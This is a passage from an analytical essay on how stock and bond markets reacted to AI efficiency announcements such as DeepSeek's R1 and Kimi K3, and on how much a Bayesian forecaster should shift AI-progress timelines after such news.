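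The contrast between the two cases is sharper after adjusting for the market. With a β of 2, the S&P 500's fall implies a 3 per cent fall in Nvidia during the K3 window, which leaves an abnormal return of −1.6 per cent. Unexplained moves of 3 per cent a day typically add up to about 4.2 per cent (3 × √2) over the window's two trading days, so Nvidia's abnormal return was well within its usual range. Nvidia also fell less than the semiconductor index, which would be odd if investors had mainly feared weaker demand for AI processors.

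The contrast among developers is less certain. MiniMax and Zhipu had not listed their shares by January 2025, so they have no returns for that month, and R1 might have hurt them just as badly. The American figures are also hard to interpret because about two-thirds of Alphabet's 6.5 per cent loss in the K3 window came on 16 July, when investors learned of the delay to Gemini. Taboga therefore has good evidence for the most important point about efficiency news, that Nvidia fell much more after R1 than after K3, but can't show whether investors had changed their view of which companies AI threatens.

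### Releases that moved prices less

Counting only the releases that came before a crash would make crashes seem like the normal reaction. A fair count also has to include similar releases after which markets moved little.

DeepSeek's V4 is probably the most useful case. The company released it in April 2026, and Gordon describes its performance as frontier-level. By July it cost $0.87 per million output tokens, while K3 cost 17 times as much. V4 could also run on processors made by the Chinese company Huawei, which should have worried Nvidia's shareholders more than a model that merely used fewer chips. Yet Gordon reports that V4 shocked markets less than DeepSeek's earlier model had. The semiconductor index did fall 5 per cent during trading on 28 April, but there were so many falls of that size in the following months that the date alone is weak evidence of a link to V4.

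Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens and was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index Taboga used until K3 appeared. The semiconductor index set its record within about a week of GLM-5.2's release. That same month, Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, launched a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and said it had trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

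The list of efficiency news should also include DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the TurboQuant paper in April 2025. Each gave investors much the same technical information they had during the later sell-off, but few were paying attention.

The size of the claimed saving poorly predicts the market's reaction. V4 was far cheaper than K3 but moved prices less. The TurboQuant post moved prices more than the paper did, although it added little new information. Surprise may explain some of this. After R1, investors had reason to expect more cheap, capable models from Chinese developers, and share prices in 2026 should already have reflected that. Market conditions probably also mattered, because TurboQuant and K3 both arrived when investors had large profits to protect and were already selling.

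### A study of 65 model releases

Borri and colleagues examined many more events. They built a weekly measure of growth in AI use from OpenRouter's records of tokens, spending and active users. They then estimated how strongly each American company's shares had moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks, and sorted the companies into five groups by this exposure. They tracked the return on the most exposed fifth minus the return on the least exposed fifth.

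Their calendar has 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they call frontier providers, and 36 from other developers. From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7 per cent on average. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent price trends, the difference was 0.9 per cent and only weakly significant, meaning that a difference that large would arise by chance up to one time in ten. Reactions to the other developers' releases were smaller.

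A typical frontier release has therefore been mildly good news for companies whose shares rise with AI use. R1 was an exception because Nvidia's shares fell after it, and the move was unusually large.

The gap between the two groups of companies began to widen before the frontier releases and levelled off about five days after them. It reached about 3.5 per cent over the period from five days before a release to ten days after. Investors may have anticipated the releases from leaks, previews and company announcements. If so, a study that starts on the release day measures only the reaction to news they had not anticipated.

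Some of the 1.7 per cent would probably have appeared without any release. In weeks with no frontier release, the most exposed companies still beat the least exposed by 0.34 per cent a week, or about 0.4 per cent over six trading days. That leaves roughly 1.3 per cent for the releases themselves. There were also 29 releases in about two years. Their 16-day windows, placed end to end, would fill 464 of roughly 540 trading days, so many of them must overlap or contain another developer's news.

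The study also provides less evidence about chipmakers than its title might suggest. The companies most exposed to AI use by this measure include the advertising software company AppLovin and the travel company Expedia. The chipmaker AMD is among the least exposed, because its shares have tended to do worse than the market when AI use grew quickly. The calendar covers releases of all kinds, most of which came with no special claim about cost. An average over 29 releases could also hide one crash and many small gains.

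### What base rate do these cases support?

To calculate a base rate, we could reasonably define a "clear reaction" as a fall of at least 5 per cent within two trading days in the chip shares most affected, after accounting for the wider market's move. R1 easily meets this definition, and Google's TurboQuant post probably does. V3, the TurboQuant paper, V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 probably do not, although the collapse in Zhipu's shares would count if the definition included rival developers.

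Markets reacted in two of the seven cases, or 29 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 71 per cent. The 29 per cent figure is almost certainly too high, because commentators remember an announcement mainly when prices move. The list leaves out efficiency papers that nobody outside the field noticed, and there must be hundreds of them.

The calendar from Borri and colleagues partly avoids this selection because it includes releases whether or not prices moved. If R1 was the only one of the 65 releases to cause a clear fall in chip shares, the rate is 1.5 per cent, with an interval from almost zero to 8 per cent. But most of the releases were not efficiency news, so the rate is probably higher for announcements that mainly claim a large saving.

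For an efficiency announcement that attracts wide attention, a rate of about 10 to 20 per cent lies between these two estimates, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. R1 is the only such announcement on record that was followed by a one-day fall as large as Nvidia's.

More data will come slowly. If the true rate were 20 per cent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 widely noticed announcements, or twelve years at five a year.

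## Were the market falls justified?

Whether a market fall was justified depends on three things: whether investors had learned anything new, whether they sold shares in companies the news would hurt, and whether prices fell by a reasonable amount. A fall can be justified on some of these points but not others.

### Was there new information?

In theory, a share price moves when investors learn something that changes a company's expected profits. It can also move when many people notice an old fact at the same time.

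The biotechnology company EntreMed is the classic example. On a Sunday in May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about two EntreMed drugs that had made large tumours in mice shrink and disappear. The company's shares had closed at about $12 on the Friday. On Monday they reached $85 and closed at $51.81, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. EntreMed's finance chief attributed the jump to publicity rather than new findings. Nature had published results for one of the drugs more than five months earlier. The shares rose 28 per cent to $15.25 at that time, but had since lost that gain.

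The old news more than quadrupled EntreMed's share price in a day, and other biotechnology shares rose too. EntreMed's shares were still closing above $30 three weeks later, so a price change can last for weeks even if investors have learned nothing new.

The fall in memory shares after Google's TurboQuant post closely resembles the EntreMed case, since the TurboQuant paper had already been public for eleven months. The fall after DeepSeek's R1 differs in that investors had reacted to EntreMed's result when Nature published it, but had not visibly reacted to DeepSeek's cost figure in December 2024. That fall could therefore have been a late correction, if prices had not yet reflected the figure.

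Public attention to DeepSeek came late. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, reports that American Google searches for "DeepSeek" jumped when R1 came out on 20 January, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network Bluesky. Posting rose slightly after the release in the groups closest to AI, such as AI researchers and computer scientists, and the main burst came a week later. On 27 January, among people who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek, AI researchers began posting about it at 19 times their usual rate, and sociologists and anthropologists at 505 times theirs.

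The Bluesky study can't show that attention caused the market fall. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the date of peak public attention partly because the market fell that day. In all eleven groups with enough data, activity peaked more than a day after 27 January began, and some of the posts were presumably about Nvidia. App store rankings are better evidence of the order of events, because DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store on Sunday 26 January, before the market opened on Monday.

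The app's popularity was new information. It was good evidence that DeepSeek could win users from OpenAI, but weak evidence about how many chips the world would need.

The delay has led some people to doubt that DeepSeek caused the fall. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* suggests that someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which Trump announced later that day. The author admits having no proof, but notes that Nvidia did not fall again after the announcement. This theory does not explain the other price moves well. Shares in the power companies Vistra and Constellation Energy also fell, according to a Bloomberg story published in Insurance Journal a year later. A tariff on chips would hurt power companies only indirectly, but they would lose business if AI needed less computing. A tariff should also have hurt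 Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips, but Meta's shares rose.

### Was the direction right?

Cheaper AI affects at least three groups of companies. Chipmakers lose if their customers need fewer chips. AI developers lose if a new rival takes their customers or forces them to cut prices. Companies that use AI gain, because they can get the same work done for less.

Zhao tested whether investors expected that third group to gain. The study covers 3,474 American companies, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and chips. Zhao classed 733 of them as highly exposed to generative AI because the subject came up at least once in their quarterly calls with investors in 2023 and 2024. Zhao measured abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025, adjusting for the market, company size and share price relative to book value.

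The highly exposed companies did about 1.2 per cent better than the others, after controlling for industry and other differences. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.1 per cent. Trump's inauguration fell on the same day as R1's release, so Zhao repeated the test with companies that had talked about tariffs or the election and found no significant effect.

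Zhao multiplied the 1.2 per cent by the exposed companies' combined market value of $16.7 trillion, which gives a gain of about $200 billion. This is probably too high, because the 1.2 per cent is an average that counts every company equally. Zhao found a stronger effect among small companies, but large companies make up most of the $16.7 trillion. Even a $200 billion gain is about a third of what Nvidia alone lost in a day. This comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek did more harm than good, because it leaves out the benefits of cheaper AI to consumers, private companies and others without listed shares.

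The exposed companies' shares continued to do better for about another month. Zhao takes this as a sign that investors had not overreacted, although EntreMed's shares also kept much of their gain for weeks. Zhao acknowledges that returns alone cannot rule out hype, so he also checked what the companies did next. Those with high exposure were more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek or similar open models, and to use DeepSeek in code they published. This gives Zhao's view some support, but companies already talking about AI would probably have continued to do so anyway.

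Zhao studied developers and hardware suppliers as a separate group, and their average abnormal return was −4.6 per cent. That average combines chipmakers with companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from fear of weaker chip demand and how much from fear of competition.

Whether Nvidia's shares should have fallen depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. The short-run estimates of this elasticity suggest somewhat lower demand for chips, and the long-run effect is unknown. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, argued on the day of the fall that much cheaper computing would expand the market and that "the markets are getting it wrong". But Nvidia could lose even if total demand for computing grew, because its profits depend on customers paying high prices for the most advanced chips, and DeepSeek had built a strong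 model with slower ones. Selling and holding Nvidia shares were therefore both defensible.

The direction of the effect is clearer in the other two cases. Kimi K3 competed directly with Zhipu's models, so investors had good reason to sell Zhipu's shares. TurboQuant could plausibly reduce demand for the fast memory that holds a KV cache, but not for Seagate's hard disks.

### Was the size right?

The day after the January fall, *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff* (McKenna, 2025) quoted Angelo Zino, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, who thought the direction of the moves made sense but added, "Maybe the magnitude of the moves didn't make as much sense." A short calculation shows what investors would have had to believe to justify a fall that large.

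Suppose a company faces one bad scenario, such as a lasting slump in chip demand, that would destroy a share d of its value. If investors previously gave that scenario a probability p and the share price falls by f, the probability must have risen by

f × (1 − p × d) ÷ d

If investors had ignored the scenario before, p is zero and the formula becomes f ÷ d. Nvidia's 17 per cent fall then implies that the probability of the slump rose by 34 percentage points if the slump would halve the company's value (17 ÷ 0.5), or by 21 points if it would destroy 80 per cent of it.

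| Loss in the bad scenario | Rise in probability, starting from zero | Rise in probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57 points | 53 points |
| 50% | 34 points | 31 points |
| 80% | 21 points | 18 points |

Raising the probability of the bad scenario from 20 to 51 per cent requires evidence that is about four times as likely if that scenario is coming as if it is not. Raising it from 20 to 38 per cent requires evidence about 2.4 times as likely. But a cheap, capable model was to be expected either way, because costs had been falling for years and V3 was close to the trend among the leading developers. The two outcomes differ mainly in how much more AI people use once it is cheaper, and R1's release provided almost no evidence about that.

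R1 made it somewhat more likely that developers could manage with fewer or less advanced chips. If R1 was 1.5 times as likely in the bad scenario as otherwise, which is a guess, the probability of that scenario would rise from 20 to about 27 per cent, and Nvidia's shares should have fallen by 4 to 7 per cent. Investors who had never heard of the trend would have had more to learn from R1, but the trend was also public information.

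Share values are also very sensitive to long-term growth, so a fall of 17 per cent need not imply a disaster. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) pointed out that small changes in the assumptions of a standard valuation model can easily take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value. In the simplest model of this kind, a company is worth

C ÷ (r − g)

where C is next year's cash flow, r is the return investors require and g is the rate at which cash flow grows forever. With r at 10 per cent and g at 6 per cent, the company is worth 25 times its cash flow. If g drops to 5.2 per cent, it is worth about 20.8 times, which is 17 per cent less. An investor could reasonably have lowered the growth estimate by 0.8 points after R1. But the same model could justify almost any price, so it can't establish that 17 per cent was right.

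Professional valuations differed, as one would expect. Nvidia's shares fell from about $143 to about $118. In *Nvidia*, Colello (2025) kept Morningstar's fair value estimate at $130, by which the shares were about 10 per cent overpriced before the fall and 9 per cent underpriced after it. Soon afterwards, Barchart reported that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuation, expected the shares to fall much further.

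McKenna wrote that the market's valuations were "frothy" and a correction was probably overdue. If Nvidia was already too expensive, the DeepSeek news may have prompted investors to correct an older mistake. The fall would then have been too large as a response to DeepSeek, but could still have brought the share price closer to the company's true value.

Some investors also sell without changing their minds about a company. A fund might hold $200 of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money. After a 17 per cent fall, the shares are worth $166, but the fund still owes $100, so only $66 is its own. If its lender won't let it owe more than that $66, it must sell $34 of shares, about a fifth of its holding, to repay part of the loan. Those sales push the price down further and can force other funds to sell.

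Forced selling has a larger effect when many investors hold the same shares. Nvidia had contributed about 4 percentage points of the American market's 26.9 per cent return over the previous year, according to Morningstar's *AI stock rout*, so many investors had large gains in one company. How much of January's fall came from forced selling is unknown. Any such selling makes the implied probabilities too high, because the formula treats the whole fall as a change of opinion.

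The same calculation applies to other falls. Zhipu's 35 per cent loss after K3 implies that the probability of losing half its value rose by 70 percentage points, or that the probability of losing 80 per cent rose by 44 points. Changes this large could be reasonable, because a company that depends on having the best Chinese open-weight model can lose much of its value when a rival releases a better one. Micron's 7.2 per cent fall after the TurboQuant post implies rises of 14 and 9 points for the same two losses, which are hard to defend because the paper had been available for most of a year.

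### A massive overreaction?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction". By then Nvidia's shares had risen 58 per cent since the fall, Insurance Journal reported. The largest technology companies had also increased their spending on data centres, which investors had feared they would cut. Eric Diton, who runs the investment firm Wealth Alliance, called that fear "just obviously not true".

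But the later recovery doesn't prove that the January 2025 price was wrong. Suppose Nvidia was worth 100 without a slump in chip demand and 50 with one, and investors correctly put the probability of a slump at 34 per cent. The right price would then be 83. In the 66 per cent of cases where no slump came, the price would return to 100, a gain of 20 per cent. The fall would then look like an overreaction, even though investors had the probability right.

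Nvidia's gain beyond its earlier price doesn't show whether the fall was justified either. If the price before DeepSeek's news is set at 100, the shares fell to 83 and then rose 58 per cent to 131, a net gain of 31 per cent. Most of that gain presumably came from profits and orders during 2025, which investors could not have known about in January.

A fair test would need many such falls, to see whether the shares usually outperformed others afterwards. There are only two clear cases, R1 and TurboQuant, and shares recovered after both. Even if each fall had carried a one-in-three risk of a slump, the chance of no slump in either case would have been 44 per cent. Economists have argued since the 1980s that share prices swing more than later dividends can justify. This makes overreaction plausible in general, but it isn't enough to tell which falls were too large.

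The next day's trading is more useful, because little could have changed overnight. According to McKenna, Nvidia had regained more than 6 per cent by Tuesday afternoon, which reduced its total loss from 17 to about 12 per cent. If a slump would halve the company's value, the implied increase in the probability of a slump fell from 34 percentage points to 24 within a day. Investors had read more analysis by then, but hardly enough to justify so large a change, so at least one of the two prices was probably wrong by a fair amount.

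The best case for the sellers comes from Fortune (2025), which argued that week that selling is the rational response to news that could overturn the assumptions behind an investment. That makes sense for an individual cautious investor, who may not want to hold a share whose value has become so uncertain. But it doesn't determine what the price should be, because every seller needs a buyer, and the buyer has to decide what the share is worth.

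Hassabis was therefore probably right that investors overreacted, but the better evidence is how little R1 revealed about future chip demand, along with the quick rebound. It is harder to justify calling the overreaction "massive". If 4 to 7 per cent was a reasonable fall, investors overshot by 10 to 13 percentage points on Monday, and by 5 to 8 points on Tuesday. An error of that size is not extraordinary, given how widely valuations of Nvidia differed.

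### Can a forecaster learn about AI progress from prices?

Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of AI progress because it can fall whether progress speeds up or slows down. A new method might make AI advance faster with fewer chips, or disappointing models might lead developers to cancel orders. Tariffs or forced selling could also lower the price.

Government bonds might seem a better guide, since their prices do not depend on any one company's profits. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it and holds it until it is repaid. If people expect AI to make them much richer, or fear that it will kill them, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher yields. News that makes either outcome seem closer should therefore raise long-term yields.

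Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on American government bonds fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

To check whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the real dates showed unusually large falls. A result that extreme would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, even after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With a window of 30 days on either side, the figure rises to 13 per cent, so the evidence is weaker.

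They then compared the yields with forecasts on the website Metaculus, where users predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The typical forecast moved to an earlier date around 17 releases and to a later date around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the predicted date moved earlier. This suggests that bond prices respond to something connected with AI progress.

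It is much less clear what investors had concluded. Under a simple economic model, the market reaction to the average release implies that investors lowered either their forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either catastrophe or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi consider those effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

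Yields could also have fallen while expected growth rose. One possible explanation is that AI's profits may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of what they gain and put some of it into bonds. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, three economists question whether investors were lowering their growth expectations. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

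Both versions of the study report that yields fell, but the fall has supported opposite conclusions. A 2025 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, introduced the first version with the answer "No". The 2026 revision concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

The result also depends on which releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models, for a total of 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open-weight ones, so the two roughly cancelled out. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. If the direction depends more on a model's licence than on its effect on forecasts,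 yields are not a simple measure of progress. Many of the best-known efficiency announcements, including R1 and K3, were open-weight releases.

Around the 30 releases, Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 mostly moved as they did around random dates, whether the Metaculus forecast had shifted to an earlier or a later date. So even releases that changed forecasters' minds had no consistent effect on Nvidia's share price.

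A price can still be useful if traders know something that forecasters don't, such as a customer's plan to cancel chip orders. The R1 case shows little sign of that. A forecaster could have read DeepSeek's V3 report in December 2024 and R1's test results on 20 January, a week before most investors reacted to either.

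## How much should a forecast of AI progress move?

A surprising efficiency gain usually justifies moving a forecast by weeks or a few months. The right amount depends on how far the gain exceeded the trend and whether the leading developers benefit from it.

### Only the surprise counts

Forecasters have built falling costs into their models for years. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it might take to train something like a human brain, and used this to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would arrive. Cotra also estimated future algorithmic progress and converted it into effective compute, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Cotra's median forecast was 2050.

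*AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, also relies on explicit growth rates. It assumed that after 2028 compute would grow 2.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.5-fold. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found these rates implausible. One of the forecasters replied that they were quick guesses with little effect on the median date.

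A forecaster who uses such a model already expects methods to need less compute next year. If the model assumes sixfold algorithmic progress a year, that is about 2.4-fold every six months, so a developer's announcement of a 2.4-fold saving over an AI model from six months ago should not change the forecast date.

If forecasters expect tomorrow's news to raise their probability on average, they should raise it today. The average change they expect from future news should therefore be zero.

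For example, a forecaster might think there is a 5 per cent chance that the pace of AI progress has changed. A striking announcement this quarter is 60 per cent likely if the pace has changed and 20 per cent likely if it has not. The overall chance of such an announcement is then 22 per cent (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2).

| This quarter | Chance | Probability afterwards that the pace has changed |
|---|---|---|
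| Striking announcement | 22% | 13.6% |
| No striking announcement | 78% | 2.6% |
| Weighted average | | 5.0% |

A forecaster who moves a predicted date earlier after every breakthrough should also move it slightly later after every quarter without one. This is easy to forget because those quarters don't make the news.

The rule holds exactly for probabilities and average dates, but only roughly for the median dates that most forecasters publish. A long run of moves in one direction is still a reason for suspicion. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being toward earlier dates would have been 1 in 32. Lifland may have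 been unlucky or too slow to accept what the early evidence implied.

A forecast's uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence comes in, but it can grow in a particular year. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, told a reader that uncertainty is most likely to grow when progress is slower than expected, because the remaining probability then spreads over more distant years.

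### Bayes' rule with odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3 ÷ 22, or about 14 per cent.

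| Starting probability | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 9% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 15% | 21% | 35% | 64% |

The starting value of 5 per cent comes from the historical share of announced gains that proved large, general and lasting. Some of those gains raised efficiency once without changing the pace of later progress, so 5 per cent is probably a little high for a change in pace. A forecaster who starts at 1 per cent instead reaches about 3 per cent after the same evidence, so the starting value affects the forecast as much as the news does.

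### Allowing for selection

The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate because people hear about an announcement only if it is striking. The forecaster needs to know how often news this striking would arrive in a year when the pace of progress had not changed.

Suppose that at the old pace, trend residuals centre on 1 and about two-thirds fall between ½ and 2. About 2.3 per cent of announcements would then have a residual of 4 or more. If the pace has quickened enough to double the typical residual, about 16 per cent would. These figures are invented, but they show how much selection matters.

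| What the forecaster sees | Chance at the old pace | Chance at the faster pace | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random announcement has a residual of at least 4 | 2.3% | 16% | 7.0 | 27% |
| The most striking of 20 has a residual of at least 4 | 37% | 97% | 2.6 | 12% |

With 100 announcements in the year, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, because at least one of them would probably look that good anyway. Choosing a comparison model that makes the result look better weakens the evidence further.

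A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance what to count, such as every model from five named developers. Ten news articles about one technical report should still count as one piece of evidence. An independent reproduction is further evidence because it could have failed.

Statistical tests for acceleration have limits too. The test by Ho and colleagues has a 38 per cent false-alarm rate, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a 5 per cent probability of acceleration to at most 12 per cent. If the test catches nine real accelerations in ten, the absence of an alarm is more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.62, or 0.16, which would lower the probability from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

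### Turning a gain into time

If a milestone requires a certain amount of effective compute, the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. Call the yearly growth factor G. A one-off surprise of factor f adds as much effective compute as ordinary growth would add in t years, where Gᵗ = f. Solving for t gives

t = ln f ÷ ln G

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, G is 24. A surprise of f = 2 is then worth 0.693 ÷ 3.178, or about 0.22 years (2.6 months). Here f is the gain beyond the existing trend, not the advertised saving.

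| Surprise | Months sooner, G = 12 | Months sooner, G = 24 | Months sooner, G = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 5-fold | 7.8 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 10-fold | 11.1 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The three columns use threefold, sixfold and ninefold algorithmic progress. A surprise gain saves less time when progress is faster, because ordinary progress would have delivered it sooner.

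These periods are shorter than a developer's lead in methods alone because developers also add compute each year. DeepSeek-V3's residual of 4.7 against Llama 3.1 405B equals about ten months of algorithmic progress, but it moves a forecast by at most six months.

A lasting change of pace has a larger effect, and the effect grows with distance. If algorithmic progress rose from sixfold to twelvefold a year for good, G would rise from 24 to 48. A milestone T years away at the old pace would arrive sooner by

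T × (1 − ln 24 ÷ ln 48)

For a milestone five years away, that is about 11 months. Dates depend on progress measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from sixfold to twelvefold algorithmic progress a year increases the speed by only 39 per cent. Doubling the speed would take 36-fold progress a year.

| Distance at the old pace | Sooner at 12-fold a year | Sooner at 36-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
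| 1 year | 2 months | 4 months |
| 5 years | 11 months | 22 months |
| 10 years | 21 months | 43 months |

A forecaster can combine the two effects by weighting each by its probability. Suppose an announcement claims a residual of 2. The claim has an even chance of holding up for frontier models, and the announcement raises the probability of a faster pace from 5 to 14 per cent. The one-off gain would bring a milestone forward by 2.6 months if it held up, so it counts for half of that, or 1.3 months. For a milestone five years away, a faster pace would bring it forward by 11 months, so the 9-point rise in probability adds about 1 month. The forecast should therefore move forward by a little over two months.

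Most published forecasts are far less precise than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the typical expert on a regular panel gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. These forecasts assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. Two months is less than 1 per cent of the 26 years between 2039 and 2065.

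### When the conversion fails

The conversion gives the wrong answer if the leading developers already had the method. The trend in their models would then already include the gain, so f is 1 for the frontier, however large the gain looks to everyone else. This is probably true of DeepSeek-V3, whose residual was about 1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its release should hardly have changed forecasts of frontier dates, but a forecaster who compared it only with Llama would have moved those dates by almost six months.

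A method can also help a large developer more than it helped the one that published it. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* notes that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at large scale. If a company with ten times DeepSeek's compute did not have them yet, its gain could be larger than the published one.

The gain also takes time to reach a released model because the developer has to train a new one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's latest revision, describes adding this delay to its model, which slowed the progress it predicts after AI automates research. The model also offers a way to check whether a gain has arrived. It assumes that the best AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, currently by 15 points a year. If G is 24, a twofold surprise should lift the best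 score about 3 points above the trend. If a gain never appears there, it probably did not help the frontier, or the developer used it to save money.

The formula also assumes that G stays the same after the news. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that this is unsafe, because developers need compute to discover better methods. In its model, METR's time horizons grow in proportion to compute growth, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. Under OpenAI's compute projection, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The experimental evidence for the model is limited, and it assumes that better software alone cannot keep speeding up progress.

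If this is even partly right, the reaction to efficiency news could matter more than the news itself. Suppose investors get scared and compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year. A milestone five years away would arrive about 17 months later if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, and five years later if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. Either delay would be much larger than the 2.6 months gained from a twofold efficiency surprise. After R1, however, the largest American technology companies raised their capital spending.

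A milestone may also include a limit on cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. If AI could already do the work at 50 times the cost of a person, its price would need to fall tenfold. Roodman estimates that prices fall 13-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold fall would take about 11 months, and an unexpected halving of the price would save about three of them. A fall in the cost of inference would therefore directly bring the milestone forward, even if it did nothing for training.

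### The frontier and the followers

Efficiency news often bears more on forecasts of who else will catch up with the best AI than on forecasts of what the best AI will do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling costs: more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level (the performance effect). The paper adapts both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to methods that need less data.

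Efficiency gains can make AI much more accessible. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a company that spent $1,000 in 2017 could spend the same in 2021 and get a better model. Pilz and colleagues describe how, as efficiency improves, a large investor reaches a new capability first, then a secondary company, and finally an individual, by which time the large investor has more advanced capabilities.

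Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods, and effective compute grows 24-fold a year for both. The follower is then ln 10 ÷ ln 24 years behind, or about 8.7 months. The effect of a twofold efficiency gain depends on who gets access to it.

| Who gains | Leader reaches the milestone | Follower reaches it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.6 months sooner | 2.6 months sooner | 8.7 months |
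| Only the follower | No change | 2.6 months sooner | 6.1 months |
| Only the leader | 2.6 months sooner | No change | 11.3 months |

The last two cases are common. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies can afford large research teams and have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but included almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. So when someone publishes a method that the leaders already use in secret, other developers get closer to the frontier, but the frontier doesn't move.

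The gap also changes for reasons unrelated to any announcement. Leaders have usually raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. It narrows if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement had little value. Followers can also skip training by downloading an open-weight model such as R1.

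R1 mainly showed that Chinese developers were catching up with American ones, and it surprised people who had tried to forecast this. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by …* (2024), 88 forecasters estimated the chance that a Chinese organisation's model would reach the top three in Chatbot Arena. Their final crowd forecast was 30 per cent. R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025, less than four months after the question opened in October 2024. This one result does not show that the forecasters were wrong, since events with a 30 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten. But it was a good reason to expect a smaller gap between Chinese and American developers from then on.

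RAND pursued the same interest in its next questions. *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek's highest scoring …* (2025) opened in May and covered DeepSeek's own progress rather than the best model in the world.

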